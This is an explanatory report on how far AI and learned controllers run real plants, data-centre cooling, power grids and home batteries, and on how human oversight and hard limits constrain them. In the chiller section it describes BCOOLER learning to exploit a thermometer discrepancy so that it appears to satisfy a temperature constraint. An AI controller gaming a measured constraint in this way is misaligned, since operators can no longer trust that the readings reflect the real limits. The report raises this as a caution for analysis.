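Language models appear to have less authority in plants. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa solutions architect says that generative AI can produce recommendations from operating data, "though not yet for closed-loop control". He is describing only his own company's customers, but a vendor would have good reason to advertise closed-loop control if it had it. Control Global also describes a Kyoto brewery where FKDPP, the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, worked in advisory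 mode. It drew up a temperature schedule for fermenting beer, which the brewmaster reviewed before setting the temperatures by hand. Fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

### Google's cooling systems

In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, and about two years later it gave AI direct control of the cooling. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the 2016 system's savings at around 40% of the energy used for cooling, the same figure that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave in the headline of its own account.

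*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the system's recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether it could do so without them. Under direct control, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system sends back the best combination that satisfies the safety constraints.

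Google's cloud software discards actions when it has low confidence in its prediction, and it checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The local control system at the data centre then checks the commands against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud software doesn't disable every check. If the AI violates a constraint, control passes smoothly to conventional rules, and operators can switch to those rules at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result.

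Improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao do not state how many setpoints the system wrote.

DeepMind and Google documented a later trial far more thoroughly. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the building-equipment company Trane on two chiller plants, which supply buildings with cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Their controller, BCOOLER, used a core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. (Luo and colleagues call that algorithm reinforcement learning, which is about as close to a primary source on the question of the label as one could ask for.)

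BCOOLER used 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes. At one site these included chilled-water temperatures between 40 and 52 °F, pump flows, and how many pumps and cooling towers to run. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because switching one on or off has effects for hours. The commands had to satisfy 59 constraints, and another 24 applied to the resulting measurements. Once a building operator had flipped a switch, the plant followed BCOOLER's output without a person approving each change, although Luo and colleagues call the output "recommendations". If BCOOLER broke a constraint by too much or found no permissible action, control went back to Trane's rules, and a person had to flip the switch again to return control to BCOOLER.

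Over three months at each site, BCOOLER used 9% less energy than those rules at one and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often.

Some of the gain came, unexpectedly, from a difference between two thermometers. One chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main supply thermometer, which had an upper limit of 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main thermometer. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it was if the main thermometer was right. If the main thermometer was reading too low, BCOOLER would have kept the water above its true limit while appearing to satisfy every constraint. In an office building this would make people feel warm, but in the reactor with the drifting sensor described earlier, it would be dangerous.

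### Why plants are a hard place to learn

Reinforcement learning improves by trying actions and observing the results, but a working plant can tolerate few bad actions. Donepudi and colleagues argue that conventional algorithms need too many trials for process control, where every trial carries risk and cost. Lazic and colleagues could explore by varying fan speeds for three hours because small temperature changes are acceptable on a server floor, but few plant managers would allow the same with the valves on a reactor.

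Learning by trial and error is even harder on slow processes. If a distillation column takes four hours to settle after each change, an algorithm can run only six clean experiments a day, and 10,000 trials would take more than four and a half years. Even BCOOLER, which acted every five minutes, collected only about 300 data points a day, and building managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks.

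Drift affects both training and the finished model. Chillers foul gradually, then improve abruptly when someone cleans them. In a refinery, a new blend of crude oil can change how a column responds to the same valve.

Data on failures is even scarcer, because operators and interlocks exist to prevent them. A policy that learns from a well-run plant's records is trained on thousands of hours of normal operation and perhaps a few minutes of the situations where its decisions matter most.

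More data doesn't necessarily help if the actions in it rarely vary. Luo and colleagues had nearly a year of data from Trane's rules, but the rules kept producing the same actions. Their first neural networks predicted energy use well, but the predictions barely depended on the actions, because weather and building load were enough to explain the data. Such a network is useless for choosing actions, even though it scores well on an ordinary accuracy test. The team found the problem by changing one input at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data BCOOLER had generated, although they had about ten times as much from Trane's rules.

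Specifying what the controller must not do was also difficult. Building managers could recognise a violation when they saw one, but they had never needed a complete list of constraints. Some of their constraints conflicted, and at times BCOOLER had no permissible action.

### Simulators, old data and hard limits

Advocates have answers to most of this. A controller can train on a simulator, where failures do no damage to the plant, and FKDPP needs unusually few trials. Donepudi and colleagues report stable control of simulated distillation after about 30 learning iterations. The simulator is the weak point, because a policy can learn to exploit an error in it as readily as a real feature of the plant. An Engineer Live article describes FKDPP as working without predefined models, which is misleading because the same article describes a high-fidelity simulator of Fadhili. FKDPP still relies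 on a model, but in training rather than in the running controller.

The simulator at Yokkaichi was built from the plant's design data. Donepudi and colleagues now describe a service in which software builds the simulator from two years of process history. That should be cheaper, but it may have the problem that Luo and colleagues found. If the old controller rarely moved a valve, the software can't learn the valve's effect from the history. Some deliberate step tests would help, but such tests are what make APC projects slow.

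Offline learning starts from existing records and penalises actions the records don't cover. BCOOLER did this with ten neural networks that started from different random values. When the ten agreed, the software trusted their average more. Written out, it kept an action only if

$$\mu_c + \alpha \sigma_c \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a constrained measurement, $\sigma_c$ is the spread between the networks, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was 1. With a limit of 45 °F and an average prediction of 44.2, a spread of 0.5 gives 44.7 and the action stays. A spread of 1.0 gives 45.2 and the software discards it. In about 5% of decisions, or roughly 14 a day, BCOOLER did the opposite with its energy predictions and favoured actions that were promising but uncertain, in order to learn from them. Those had to pass the constraint check too.

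This is a sensible precaution, but agreement between the networks is only a rough indication that their predictions are correct. All ten learned from the same data, so if a sensor was wrong throughout, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong.

Hard limits are the strongest of these safeguards and work whatever the model does, but they guarantee only that the commands stay within bounds. Luo and colleagues could ensure that the software never sent a forbidden setpoint, but keeping the measurements within limits depended on accurate predictions. In practice, measurements sometimes went outside their limits under both BCOOLER and the old rules. That was acceptable for water temperatures in a shopping centre but would not be for the pressure in a vessel of butadiene. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, conventional interlocks provide the last protection, and the learned controllers did not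 replace them.

### Are the savings real?

The four main cases differ most in what they used for comparison.

| Installation | Commands written | Reported run | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | 2 valve positions | 35 days, then most of a year | Earlier manual control | 40% less steam |
| Fadhili acid gas unit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
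| Google data centres | Not stated | About nine months | Performance before AI control | About 30% better cooling efficiency |
| Two commercial chiller plants | 12 settings | Three months each | Tuned rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |

The commercial trial made the fairest comparison. BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlled the cooling on alternate days, so weather and occupancy were similar for both. The team excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. They had also tuned Trane's rules before the trial, which made the baseline stronger than it would be in a typical building.

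The 9% and 13% savings may overstate what BCOOLER would save over a full year. It did best when the weather was cool and the load low, and both trials ran in the months between hot and cold seasons. The team also weighted the results by time, which may overstate the reduction in electricity use. If a plant spent half its hours at 200 kW, where the AI saves 15%, and half at 600 kW, where it saves 5%, the average over time would be 10%, but electricity use would fall by only 7.5%. The economics survey treats the trials as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right.

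Google's 30% figure is based on a much weaker comparison. Measuring the energy used per unit of cooling removes some of the effect of a busier data centre, but weather and equipment upgrades can still change the result. The published graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average for a system that had been in control for about nine months, so it isn't clear which months each point includes. Google used a narrower operating range and a different measure under direct control, so the drop from 40% in advisory mode to 30% isn't evidence that people did better.

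The 40% saving at Yokkaichi is measured against how the plant ran before, which is a fair comparison for its managers' purposes but weak evidence that reinforcement learning beats other automation. One of the plant's staff remarked that a person can't operate two valves at once. Any controller that coordinated both might have saved a good part of the steam, although the plant's attempts with APC had failed. Those attempts presumably did not get the eighteen months of joint work with the vendor and the government subsidy that the AI project received.

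Savings measured in simulation should be considered separately from savings on real equipment. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) reports a 22% improvement over the built-in controller of a simulated data centre. The simulation had none of the broken sensors and contradictory constraints that Luo and colleagues spent months dealing with.

None of the four cases reports a comparison with a well-maintained MPC. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for process plants, because MPC installations often decay from neglect, while installing any new controller brings fresh engineering attention, repaired sensors and a motivated team. Lazic and colleagues did use the same MPC optimiser with both of their learned models, but the better model's measured advantage depended on the analysis. It was 6.5% in periods close to target and 0.6% in the raw averages. A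 plant could test whether a learned controller is better than a well-maintained MPC by repairing its MPC first and then alternating the two. On a slow column, each turn would need to last several days, and the test would have to continue through at least one change of feedstock.

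## Transmission grid dispatch and balancing

A transmission grid carries power at high voltage between regions, and generation has to match consumption at every moment. When generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops below its target, which is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Grid operators keep the balance with a series of controllers, most of which predate machine learning. The slowest stage runs the day before and the fastest acts within hundredths of a second, and each stage makes up for errors left by the slower ones.

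### The dispatch chain

The table shows the usual arrangement at the large US grid operators. In much of Europe, power station owners schedule their own units, and the grid operator buys adjustments to keep supply and demand balanced.

| Stage | Time scale | Who or what acts | Learned parts | What a control-room operator may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead commitment | The day before | Optimisation software chooses which power stations to start, and staff review the plan | Often the demand, wind and solar forecasts | The forecast, the amount of reserve, extra stations to start |
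| Dispatch | About every 5 minutes | Optimisation software sets a megawatt target for each generator | Often the short-term forecasts | An offset to the forecast, line limits, single targets |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | A program in the EMS sends raise and lower signals to selected generators | Normally none | Which generators take part, and whether the program runs |
| Governors | Seconds | A device on each generator adjusts its power | Normally none | Nothing at the time; plant engineers choose the settings beforehand |
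| Protective relays | Hundredths to tenths of a second | A relay trips a breaker | Rarely any | Nothing until afterwards, when the operator may reclose the breaker |

Commitment comes first because a large steam power station can take many hours to start. The software looks for the cheapest set of units that can meet forecast demand, keep some capacity in reserve and avoid overloading any line. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units. If each could be on or off, the number of combinations for a single hour would have 377 digits, so the software uses mathematical programming to rule out most of them without checking each one.

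Dispatch then sets how much each running unit should produce. Suppose demand is 900 MW, and a cheap generator can supply 600 MW while a more expensive one supplies the rest. If the line from the cheap generator can carry only 500 MW, the software assigns that generator 500 MW and the more expensive one 400 MW. The software sends these targets electronically, and at many plants the control system follows them without anyone approving each one. The control-room operator supervises and mostly influences the result by changing the inputs to the calculation.

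Governors work without any message from the control room. Each one measures the frequency and adjusts its own generator's power by

$$\Delta P = -\frac{1}{R}\,\frac{\Delta f}{f_0}\,P_{\max}$$

where $\Delta f$ is the deviation from the target frequency $f_0$, $P_{\max}$ is the generator's capacity and $R$ is a setting called droop, often 5%. If the frequency falls by 0.06 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, a 400 MW generator with 5% droop adds 8 MW. (This ignores the dead band that stops governors from reacting to tiny deviations.) Governors stop the frequency from falling further but don't bring it back to 60 Hz, for the same reason that the purely proportional controller left the tank 20 cm too full.

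Relays act even faster. One commercial relay uses a nine-neuron network to help decide whether to reclose a breaker, a rare example of a learned model in equipment this fast.

### Area control error

Automatic generation control does the job of the second term in a PID controller and removes the error that the governors leave. It has a complication that a tank doesn't have. Large grids consist of several balancing areas joined by tie lines, all at nearly the same frequency, and each area is supposed to correct only its own imbalance. The program therefore calculates the area control error, or ACE. In its basic form:

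$$\text{ACE} = (I_a - I_s) - 10B\,(f_a - f_s)$$

Here $I_a$ and $I_s$ are the actual and scheduled interchange, meaning exports minus imports in megawatts, and $f_a$ and $f_s$ are the actual and scheduled frequency. $B$ is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, which represents how much the area should adjust its power to help correct a frequency deviation. The factor of 10 converts $B$ to megawatts per hertz.

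Suppose an area is exporting 520 MW against a schedule of 500 MW, the frequency is 59.98 Hz, and $B$ is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz. Then

$$\text{ACE} = (520 - 500) - 10(-50)(59.98 - 60) = 20 - 10 = +10 \text{ MW}$$

A positive ACE means the area is generating too much, so the program lowers its generation by 10 MW.

The area cuts generation even though the frequency is already low because it is exporting 20 MW more than scheduled, and its share of supporting the frequency is only 10 MW. If there is just one other area, with the same bias, that area is importing 20 MW more than scheduled, so its ACE is −20 − 10 = −30 MW. It raises generation by 30 MW while the first area lowers its own by 10 MW. The net increase of 20 MW is what two areas with a combined bias of 100 MW per 0.1 Hz need to recover 0.02 Hz, and the interchange also returns to schedule.

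This formula leaves little for a model to learn. Learning might be more useful for choosing which generators should supply the correction, because some respond faster than others and some sit behind a congested line. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to coordinate frequency control for the East China Grid. The grid model included 579 generators at 216 power plants, along with 49 important tie lines and similar bottlenecks. The agents chose an adjustment for each plant in under 20 milliseconds, and the plant's generators shared it in proportion to their capacity or reserves. The tests used real operating data from the grid but did not involve controlling it, which would be a much larger step.

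### A forecast that moves generators

Learned software affects dispatch and balancing mostly through forecasts. Suppose a learned model predicts demand of 29,700 MW for the next dispatch interval, but actual demand is 30,000 MW. The dispatch software then schedules 300 MW too little generation. Automatic generation control makes up the difference using regulation, which is capacity that some generators hold back for these corrections. If only 200 MW of regulation is available, a shortfall of 100 MW remains.

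Customers keep their power because the missing 100 MW flows in from neighbouring areas. In a large interconnection, the frequency barely moves, interchange falls 100 MW below schedule, and the area control error (ACE) is about −100 MW. But the area has used up its regulation, so if a generator fails in the same few minutes, automatic generation control cannot add more power and the operator has to call on other reserves.

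A demand forecast controls generators indirectly, through the dispatch program, so how long a forecast error lasts depends on that program. If each run starts from measured demand, the next run replaces most of the missing generation. If the program keeps using the same faulty forecast, the error recurs in each five-minute run until an operator adds an offset. An error of the same size in the previous day's forecast could be more serious, because the software might leave off a power station that takes eight hours to start.

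Real forecasts can be wrong by much more when behaviour changes. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic at PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. On the 30,000 MW system above, that would be about 3,100 MW, ten times the error in the example. People would soon notice a drop of that size, which leaves too much generation instead of too little. Slow drift is harder to deal with, and Walter and colleagues admit it can be difficult to tell when a model has become bad enough to retrain or replace with a backup.

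Errors in inputs other than forecasts can also distort dispatch. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to incorrect input data in the dispatch program, and some of these problems could go undetected for more than six months. In 2025 ERCOT was developing a tool that uses statistical tests and learned models to find such errors. The learned models diagnose problems for staff and change nothing themselves, so they could make dispatch safer without controlling it.

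### What grid operators report

NERC's industry survey, now about two years old, drew 47 responses and scored uses of AI from 0 to 5. Load forecasting averaged 2.83, while switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening and closing breakers, averaged 1.08. The difference makes sense because later stages can correct a poor forecast, but a wrong switching order can cut power to a town or injure a line worker.

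The survey is weak evidence of how common either use is. Organisations with an AI project may have been more likely to reply, and 47 responses cover only part of a large industry. The averages also don't show how much the scores varied, since 2.83 could come from 47 middling scores or from a little over half the respondents giving a 5 and the rest a 0.

By August 2025, ERCOT was using two machine-learning forecasting tools, one for how much energy batteries have stored and one for large customers that can vary their demand. The forecasts are updated every hour and cover up to a week ahead, with five-minute steps for the first two hours. They are usually an average of several models, and a separate neural network helps in extreme weather. Staff see the results in a web-based tool for analysing market problems. ERCOT doesn't describe a direct connection from these forecasts to dispatch, so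 it is safest to classify the tools as forecasting aids for people.

ERCOT lists uses closer to dispatch only as possibilities. One is to speed up the calculation that finds the cheapest way to run generators so that the grid keeps working if a line or generator fails. This takes so much computing that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time. A machine-learning model that quickly approximates the calculation could screen more cases, and a conventional program could then check the important ones. The obstacles ERCOT lists are mostly ordinary ones, such as scattered data, staff with little training in machine learning, and limits on cloud computing under the NERC CIP security standards.

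PJM abandoned two machine-learning tools, mainly because of the work they required. Volunteers built a model to forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids. It did well enough on some connections that PJM planned to put it into production, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. A second model used the text of outage tickets to identify new equipment that was about to go live. That text had to be prepared differently for each company that submitted tickets, so PJM left that identification to its staff.

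PJM came closer to learned control in a study of load shedding, deliberately cutting off customers to prevent a wider blackout. After a severe windstorm in 2022, the grid had 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service, and PJM ordered a utility to shed load before another failure could start a cascade. PJM's existing procedures are designed for a single failure and a single overloaded element. The new method calculates how much load to cut when there are several, then uses a learned clustering algorithm to propose alternative groups of local lines to switch off. The tests succeeded, but Walter and colleagues report that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to the utility to carry out.

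European practice appears similar, though the evidence is thinner. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, published *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a brochure from a working group with a French convenor. It says transmission and distribution operators can use these tools to improve forecasts, plan maintenance and help control-room staff make decisions.

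### Language models in the control room

Language models in control rooms mostly find information and run studies. PJM tested a chatbot that searches its manuals and market rules, and found that it was imperfect but could save a lot of time. CAISO, which operates most of California's grid, is piloting software with the company OATI. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that the software would help with reports of equipment outages, which engineers otherwise read one by one before calculating the effects on the grid. The model doesn't operate power lines, but a mistake could still matter if an engineer relied on a summary that left out a failed line.

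The best documented proposal is eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). An operator might ask whether the grid would stay stable after a particular fault. The software writes a short program that fetches the necessary files and runs an established simulation tool. If the simulation shows a cascade of outages, the software writes another program to test changes in generation, or possibly in switching, that might prevent it. The operator then reviews the options.

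*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from NLR (formerly NREL), places generative AI tools in a sequence based on the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experts make fast decisions. The operator sees an alarm, recalls a similar case, tests a response in a simulation, and changes generation or issues an instruction. Software can help with the recall and the simulation while leaving the last step to the operator.

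To check the AI's answers, Choi and colleagues would use a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that takes in live measurements. This should catch many invented or physically impossible answers. It can't catch a mistake that the twin shares. If a breaker is open but the data shows it as closed, the language model may recommend a plan that works in the simulation and overloads a line on the real grid. (Missing information about a line outage disabled one grid operator's monitoring software on the day of the 2003 North American blackout, long before language models.)

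Choi and colleagues also propose training a generative model to estimate the state of the grid, which would give it more influence than a chatbot has. Grid operators don't measure everything, so software called a state estimator calculates the rest from the available measurements and a model of the network. The generative model would learn to do this by predicting measurements hidden from it during training. Dispatch relies on these estimates to keep power flows within limits. If a line with a 500 MW limit carries 520 MW but the estimate is 490 MW, the overload could remain in place. A learned state estimator would therefore have indirect control even if every recommendation from the chatbot went to a person.

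GridMind, a decision-support tool from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, works much like eGridGPT. According to the publicity text *Argonne's GridMind powering the control room of the future with AI agents*, its agents coordinate different kinds of grid study through ordinary conversation and use proven tools for the calculations.

### Learned dispatch in China

The most direct claims of learned control over a working grid come from China. GEIRI North America, a California research institute belonging to the Chinese utility State Grid, developed an early project also named Grid Mind but unrelated to Argonne's. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presented reinforcement learning as a way to control voltages, and eventually dispatch, using fast synchronised measurements from across the grid.

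State Grid's company in Jiangsu province later installed a prototype in its control centre. According to the 2020 abstract *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, the prototype exchanged data with the EMS every five minutes and chose actions to keep voltages in range and reduce losses without overloading lines. It made each choice in less than 20 milliseconds. Engineers trained it offline, then periodically trained it further on newer data.

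The abstract establishes that the software was in the control centre and performed well on real snapshots of the grid, but not that its commands reached any equipment. Reports of the project can easily give the impression that AI was controlling Jiangsu's voltages. The software could have read a snapshot every five minutes, calculated an action and tested it only in a simulator, which would be shadow running. It could also have advised operators or acted by itself. Its 20-millisecond calculation time doesn't show which of these happened, since a slower conventional optimiser might also finish within the five-minute cycle.

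A 2026 pilot in Xinchang County, in neighbouring Zhejiang province, is stronger evidence of AI operating grid equipment. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the system uses reinforcement learning. On 12 June, strong solar output sent power backwards through the local network. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed the operating mode of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines, which ended the reverse flow.

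If the account is accurate, a learned system changed the state of grid equipment. But the Xinhua article doesn't mention whether a dispatcher had to approve the commands, so the system may have acted in a closed loop or only after approval. The lines are local and well below transmission voltage, although the system coordinates with the main grid. An error there would probably affect a county, whereas a similar error on a major transmission line could spread across a region.

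Xinhua also reports that the local rate of renewable energy use rose about 32% from the year before. That figure can't show how well the agent works, because weather, new equipment and better solar forecasts could all have contributed. A log of the agent's commands, with the time of any human approval and the resulting line flows, would be much more useful.

### Closed loops without learning, and learning without a grid

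RTE, the French transmission operator, has zonal controllers that act automatically without machine learning. Each controller manages a small part of the network. When a line is approaching an overload, the controller can reduce the output of wind or solar farms or change how the lines connect, without a dispatcher approving each action. Engineers specify the network model and the rules for choosing an action, so they can examine why the controller acted and what it may do next.

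These controllers are a useful comparison for the Chinese pilots because they have more authority than an AI adviser in a US control room but no learned component. Their use shows that a utility can accept automatic switching when the zone is small and the possible actions are known in advance. To be worth adopting, a learned controller would have to do something they can't, such as coordinate many zones or find unusual combinations of actions.

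RTE, the French transmission grid operator, has explored AI control of power grids in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants submit an agent that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps. Lines fail, demand changes, and the agent tries to prevent a blackout by shifting generation or rearranging the connections inside substations. Rearranging connections costs little, but the number of choices grows quickly. A substation with two busbars (common conductors) and six connections has $2^5 = 32$ arrangements, since swapping the names of the busbars changes nothing. Ten such substations have $32^{10}$, or about a million billion. Human operators use only a small number of these, so a learned agent might well find good ones that nobody has tried.

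Researchers also use the competition grids as benchmarks for other work. *基于分层强化学习的新型电力系统在线稳态调度* (赵, 仇 and colleagues, 2023) presents a dispatch method that first selects important points on the grid, which reduces the number of choices, and then decides how to adjust them. The tests used a 2022 competition grid and two other test systems. State Grid's Shanghai company took part in the research, but that doesn't mean the method runs in Shanghai's control room.

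Good scores in these competitions are evidence that learning can handle a very large set of actions, but poor evidence that it is ready for a control room. One of the benchmark grids has 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), whereas the model NREL uses for the western North American grid has 15,973. A simulated breaker opens on command, and the contestants can replay a blackout thousands of times. The agents can also try an action in the simulator before they commit to it, using nearly the same physics that will determine the result. A simulator used on a real grid may have a wrong breaker position or an outdated line limit.

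### Many AI systems on one grid

A learned controller that works well alone might behave differently alongside other learned controllers. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined this with a simple economic model. The players are companies that run generators and "aggregators" that buy power for groups of customers. They are not control-room operators, though RAND's plain-language summary calls them "grid operators".

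Each generator chooses its output $P_i$ and receives a payoff of

$$u_i = -(\alpha_i P_i^2 + \beta_i P_i) - \lambda\,\Big|\,P_0 + P_{loss} + \sum_{j \in E} P_j - \sum_{j \in G} P_j\,\Big|$$

The first part is the cost of generation. The second is a large penalty for any mismatch between supply from the generators $G$ and demand, which consists of the aggregators' loads $E$, other loads $P_0$ and losses on the lines. Aggregators face the same penalty but gain from consumption. One player at a time may change its action, and it chooses action $a$ with probability

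$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

where a higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. For example, with $T = 1$ and three actions worth 0, −1 and −5, the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The bad action is rare, but a player with 1,000 turns would choose it about five times.

Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and twelve generators and the same number of aggregators, and ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. Players with AI could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. A few AI players helped the system reach its best result faster, but as their number rose, more runs fell into a much worse state and stayed there. An AI player occasionally made a large, bad move, and the next players often couldn't compensate for it. Players without AI also made bad moves, but only small ones.

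In the simulations, mixing players with and without AI worked best when those with AI were in the minority, and those without it had a steadying effect. The results therefore don't show that mixing is harmful in itself. In the model, players without AI just have fewer options. They don't struggle to make sense of the other players' unexpected moves, although RAND's summary says they do.

The result also may not concern AI at all. The model represents AI as access to a wider range of actions, with the same small chance of choosing a terrible one. Three other advantages did not cause the same decline: more frequent turns, fewer communication failures and a higher chance of choosing the best action. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the original model's results. In their version, some runs fell into the bad state even before they added a distinction between players with and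 without AI. They present the work as exploratory, and RAND published it as a working paper without formal peer review.

The model is still useful for thinking about limits. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI players to small moves as well, the runs settled at a stable result. This restriction resembles the rate limit on the reactor's setpoint, which gives other equipment time to respond. But the stable result was worse than when a few players had the full range of actions. The restricted system settled near −970,000, compared with roughly −15,000 in that case and −4.5 million in the bad state, on a scale where zero is about the best possible.

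## Distribution networks, batteries and customer devices

A distribution network carries power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. Companies let software control equipment more readily here than on the transmission grid. Each home battery or car charger handles only a few kilowatts, so a mistake at one house rarely affects anyone beyond its street, and nobody could operate 100,000 of these devices by hand.

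The last of these reasons assumes that the mistakes are independent. Suppose 200,000 home batteries of 5 kW have separate controllers, each with a 1% chance of wrongly discharging its battery on a given evening. On average, 2,000 batteries discharge by mistake, adding 10 MW. The total rarely differs from that by more than 1 MW. Now suppose one program controls all the batteries and has the same 1% chance of failing. The average error is still 10 MW, but on about one evening in 100 all the batteries discharge at once, adding 1,000 MW.

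### Restoring power on a feeder

A feeder is a line that leaves a substation and typically serves hundreds or thousands of customers. An example feeder has four sections, A to D, that each use 2 MW. It has a breaker at the substation, a remotely controlled switch between each pair of adjacent sections, and a normally open switch at the far end that can connect section D to a neighbouring feeder.

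A tree falls on section C. A relay detects the fault current and trips the substation breaker, which cuts off all four sections. The breaker usually recloses once or twice in case the tree has fallen clear. If the fault is still there, restoration software reads the fault detectors at the switches. The detectors between A and B and between B and C recorded a surge, but the one between C and D didn't, so the fault must be in C. The software opens the switches on both sides of C and closes the substation breaker, which restores A and B. It then checks whether the neighbouring feeder can carry another 2 MW and, if so, closes the far switch to restore D. Section C stays off until a crew repairs it.

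This sequence needs only fixed logic and an ordinary power-flow calculation. A learned forecast could improve the last check, since section D might use 2 MW now but 3.5 MW once people get home and plug in their cars. The forecast would then indirectly control the far switch. Control-room staff can disable the automation and need to do so before anyone works on the line, because a switch that closes by itself could kill a worker.

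There is little evidence of machine learning being used to restore power on working feeders. RAND says grid operators have started to use AI to isolate faults, but it names no utility and doesn't describe what the AI does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning on a Real-World Power Grid Control Problem* (2026), a student project at the German university FAU, trained an agent to decide from voltage and current measurements whether to trip a line or wait. The network was simulated, despite the title.

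In distribution control rooms, language models seem to have an advisory role, as they do in transmission. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an assistant that chooses and runs grid studies, then makes recommendations to an operator who keeps final authority. The page claims that operators accept 70–85% of the recommendations but doesn't name a utility or give the number of recommendations.

### A battery that trades

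A large battery earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Consider one that can charge or discharge at 100 MW and store 200 MWh. A learned model forecasts the price $p_t$ for each hour, and an optimiser chooses how much energy to buy, $c_t$, and sell, $d_t$:

$$\max \sum_t p_t\,(d_t - c_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.85\,c_t - d_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the stored energy, which must stay between 0 and 200 MWh. Neither $c_t$ nor $d_t$ may exceed 100 MWh in an hour. The factor 0.85 accounts for energy lost in charging and discharging.

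If the model forecasts £40 per MWh overnight and £120 in the evening, the optimiser buys about 235 MWh for £9,400 and plans to sell 200 MWh for £24,000. The site's controller turns the schedule into charge and discharge commands, usually without anyone approving each one. If the evening price turns out to be £45, the sale brings in £9,000 and the owner loses £400, even though the battery worked normally.

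The forecast controls the battery indirectly, though traders can change or stop the schedule. The battery management system applies fixed limits on cell voltage and temperature, and can disconnect the battery regardless of the schedule. In Britain, the grid operator can also pay for a change at short notice.

Reinforcement learning could replace the forecast and the optimiser with a single policy. A 2026 presentation from HTWG Konstanz, a German university of applied sciences, compares a rule-based controller with three learned ones. The training data covered November 2024, and the test data covered the first week of November 2025. This is a limited test because it used only one week of historical prices and involved no real battery.

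A bad forecast matters more when many batteries share it. Kraken, a British energy software company, says in *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025) that it manages about half of the UK's grid-scale batteries, or "a couple of GW". If a shared forecast led all of them to sell in the same half-hour, their sales would lower the price, so software at that scale has to account for its effect on the market. The article doesn't explain how Kraken makes its trading decisions or which parts of the process use machine learning.

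### Aggregators and virtual power plants

An aggregator controls many customers' devices and sells the combined effect to a utility or grid operator. Together, the devices are often called a virtual power plant.

For example, a driver plugs in a car at 6 pm and needs it by 7 am, and charging takes three hours. The aggregator's software forecasts prices and demand, possibly with a learned model, and an optimiser chooses the cheapest three hours that meet the deadline. The software sends the command to the car or charger and revises the plan as the device reports its progress. The car limits its own charging current, and the driver can normally override the schedule and charge immediately. With thermostats, the aggregator changes a temperature setpoint, and the customer can change it back.

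Kraken usually sends its commands through the cloud service of the device's manufacturer, so the manufacturer could also block or change them. In March 2025 Kraken had more than 270,000 devices, mostly electric cars, with over 1.7 GW of controllable load. That is about 6.3 kW per device, which suggests the total is close to what the devices would use if they all ran at once. In *Residential VPP hits 2GW*, the company later claimed to have more than 500,000 devices.

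Kraken estimates that scheduling cut carbon dioxide emissions by 8,900 tonnes in a year, compared with charging every car as soon as it was plugged in. A simple timer set for the middle of the night would probably have achieved much of that reduction.

California has better evidence of how much power home batteries deliver. pv magazine USA's *California's home batteries are replacing gas plants and saving hundreds of millions* (2025) reports that more than 100,000 batteries supplied an average of 539 MW for two hours in a test on 29 July 2025, cutting the state's peak demand by about 1.9%. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, did the analysis. Tesla and Sunrun, the two biggest aggregators in the test, commissioned it, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Tesla, Sunrun hail ‘win-win for the household and the grid’*.

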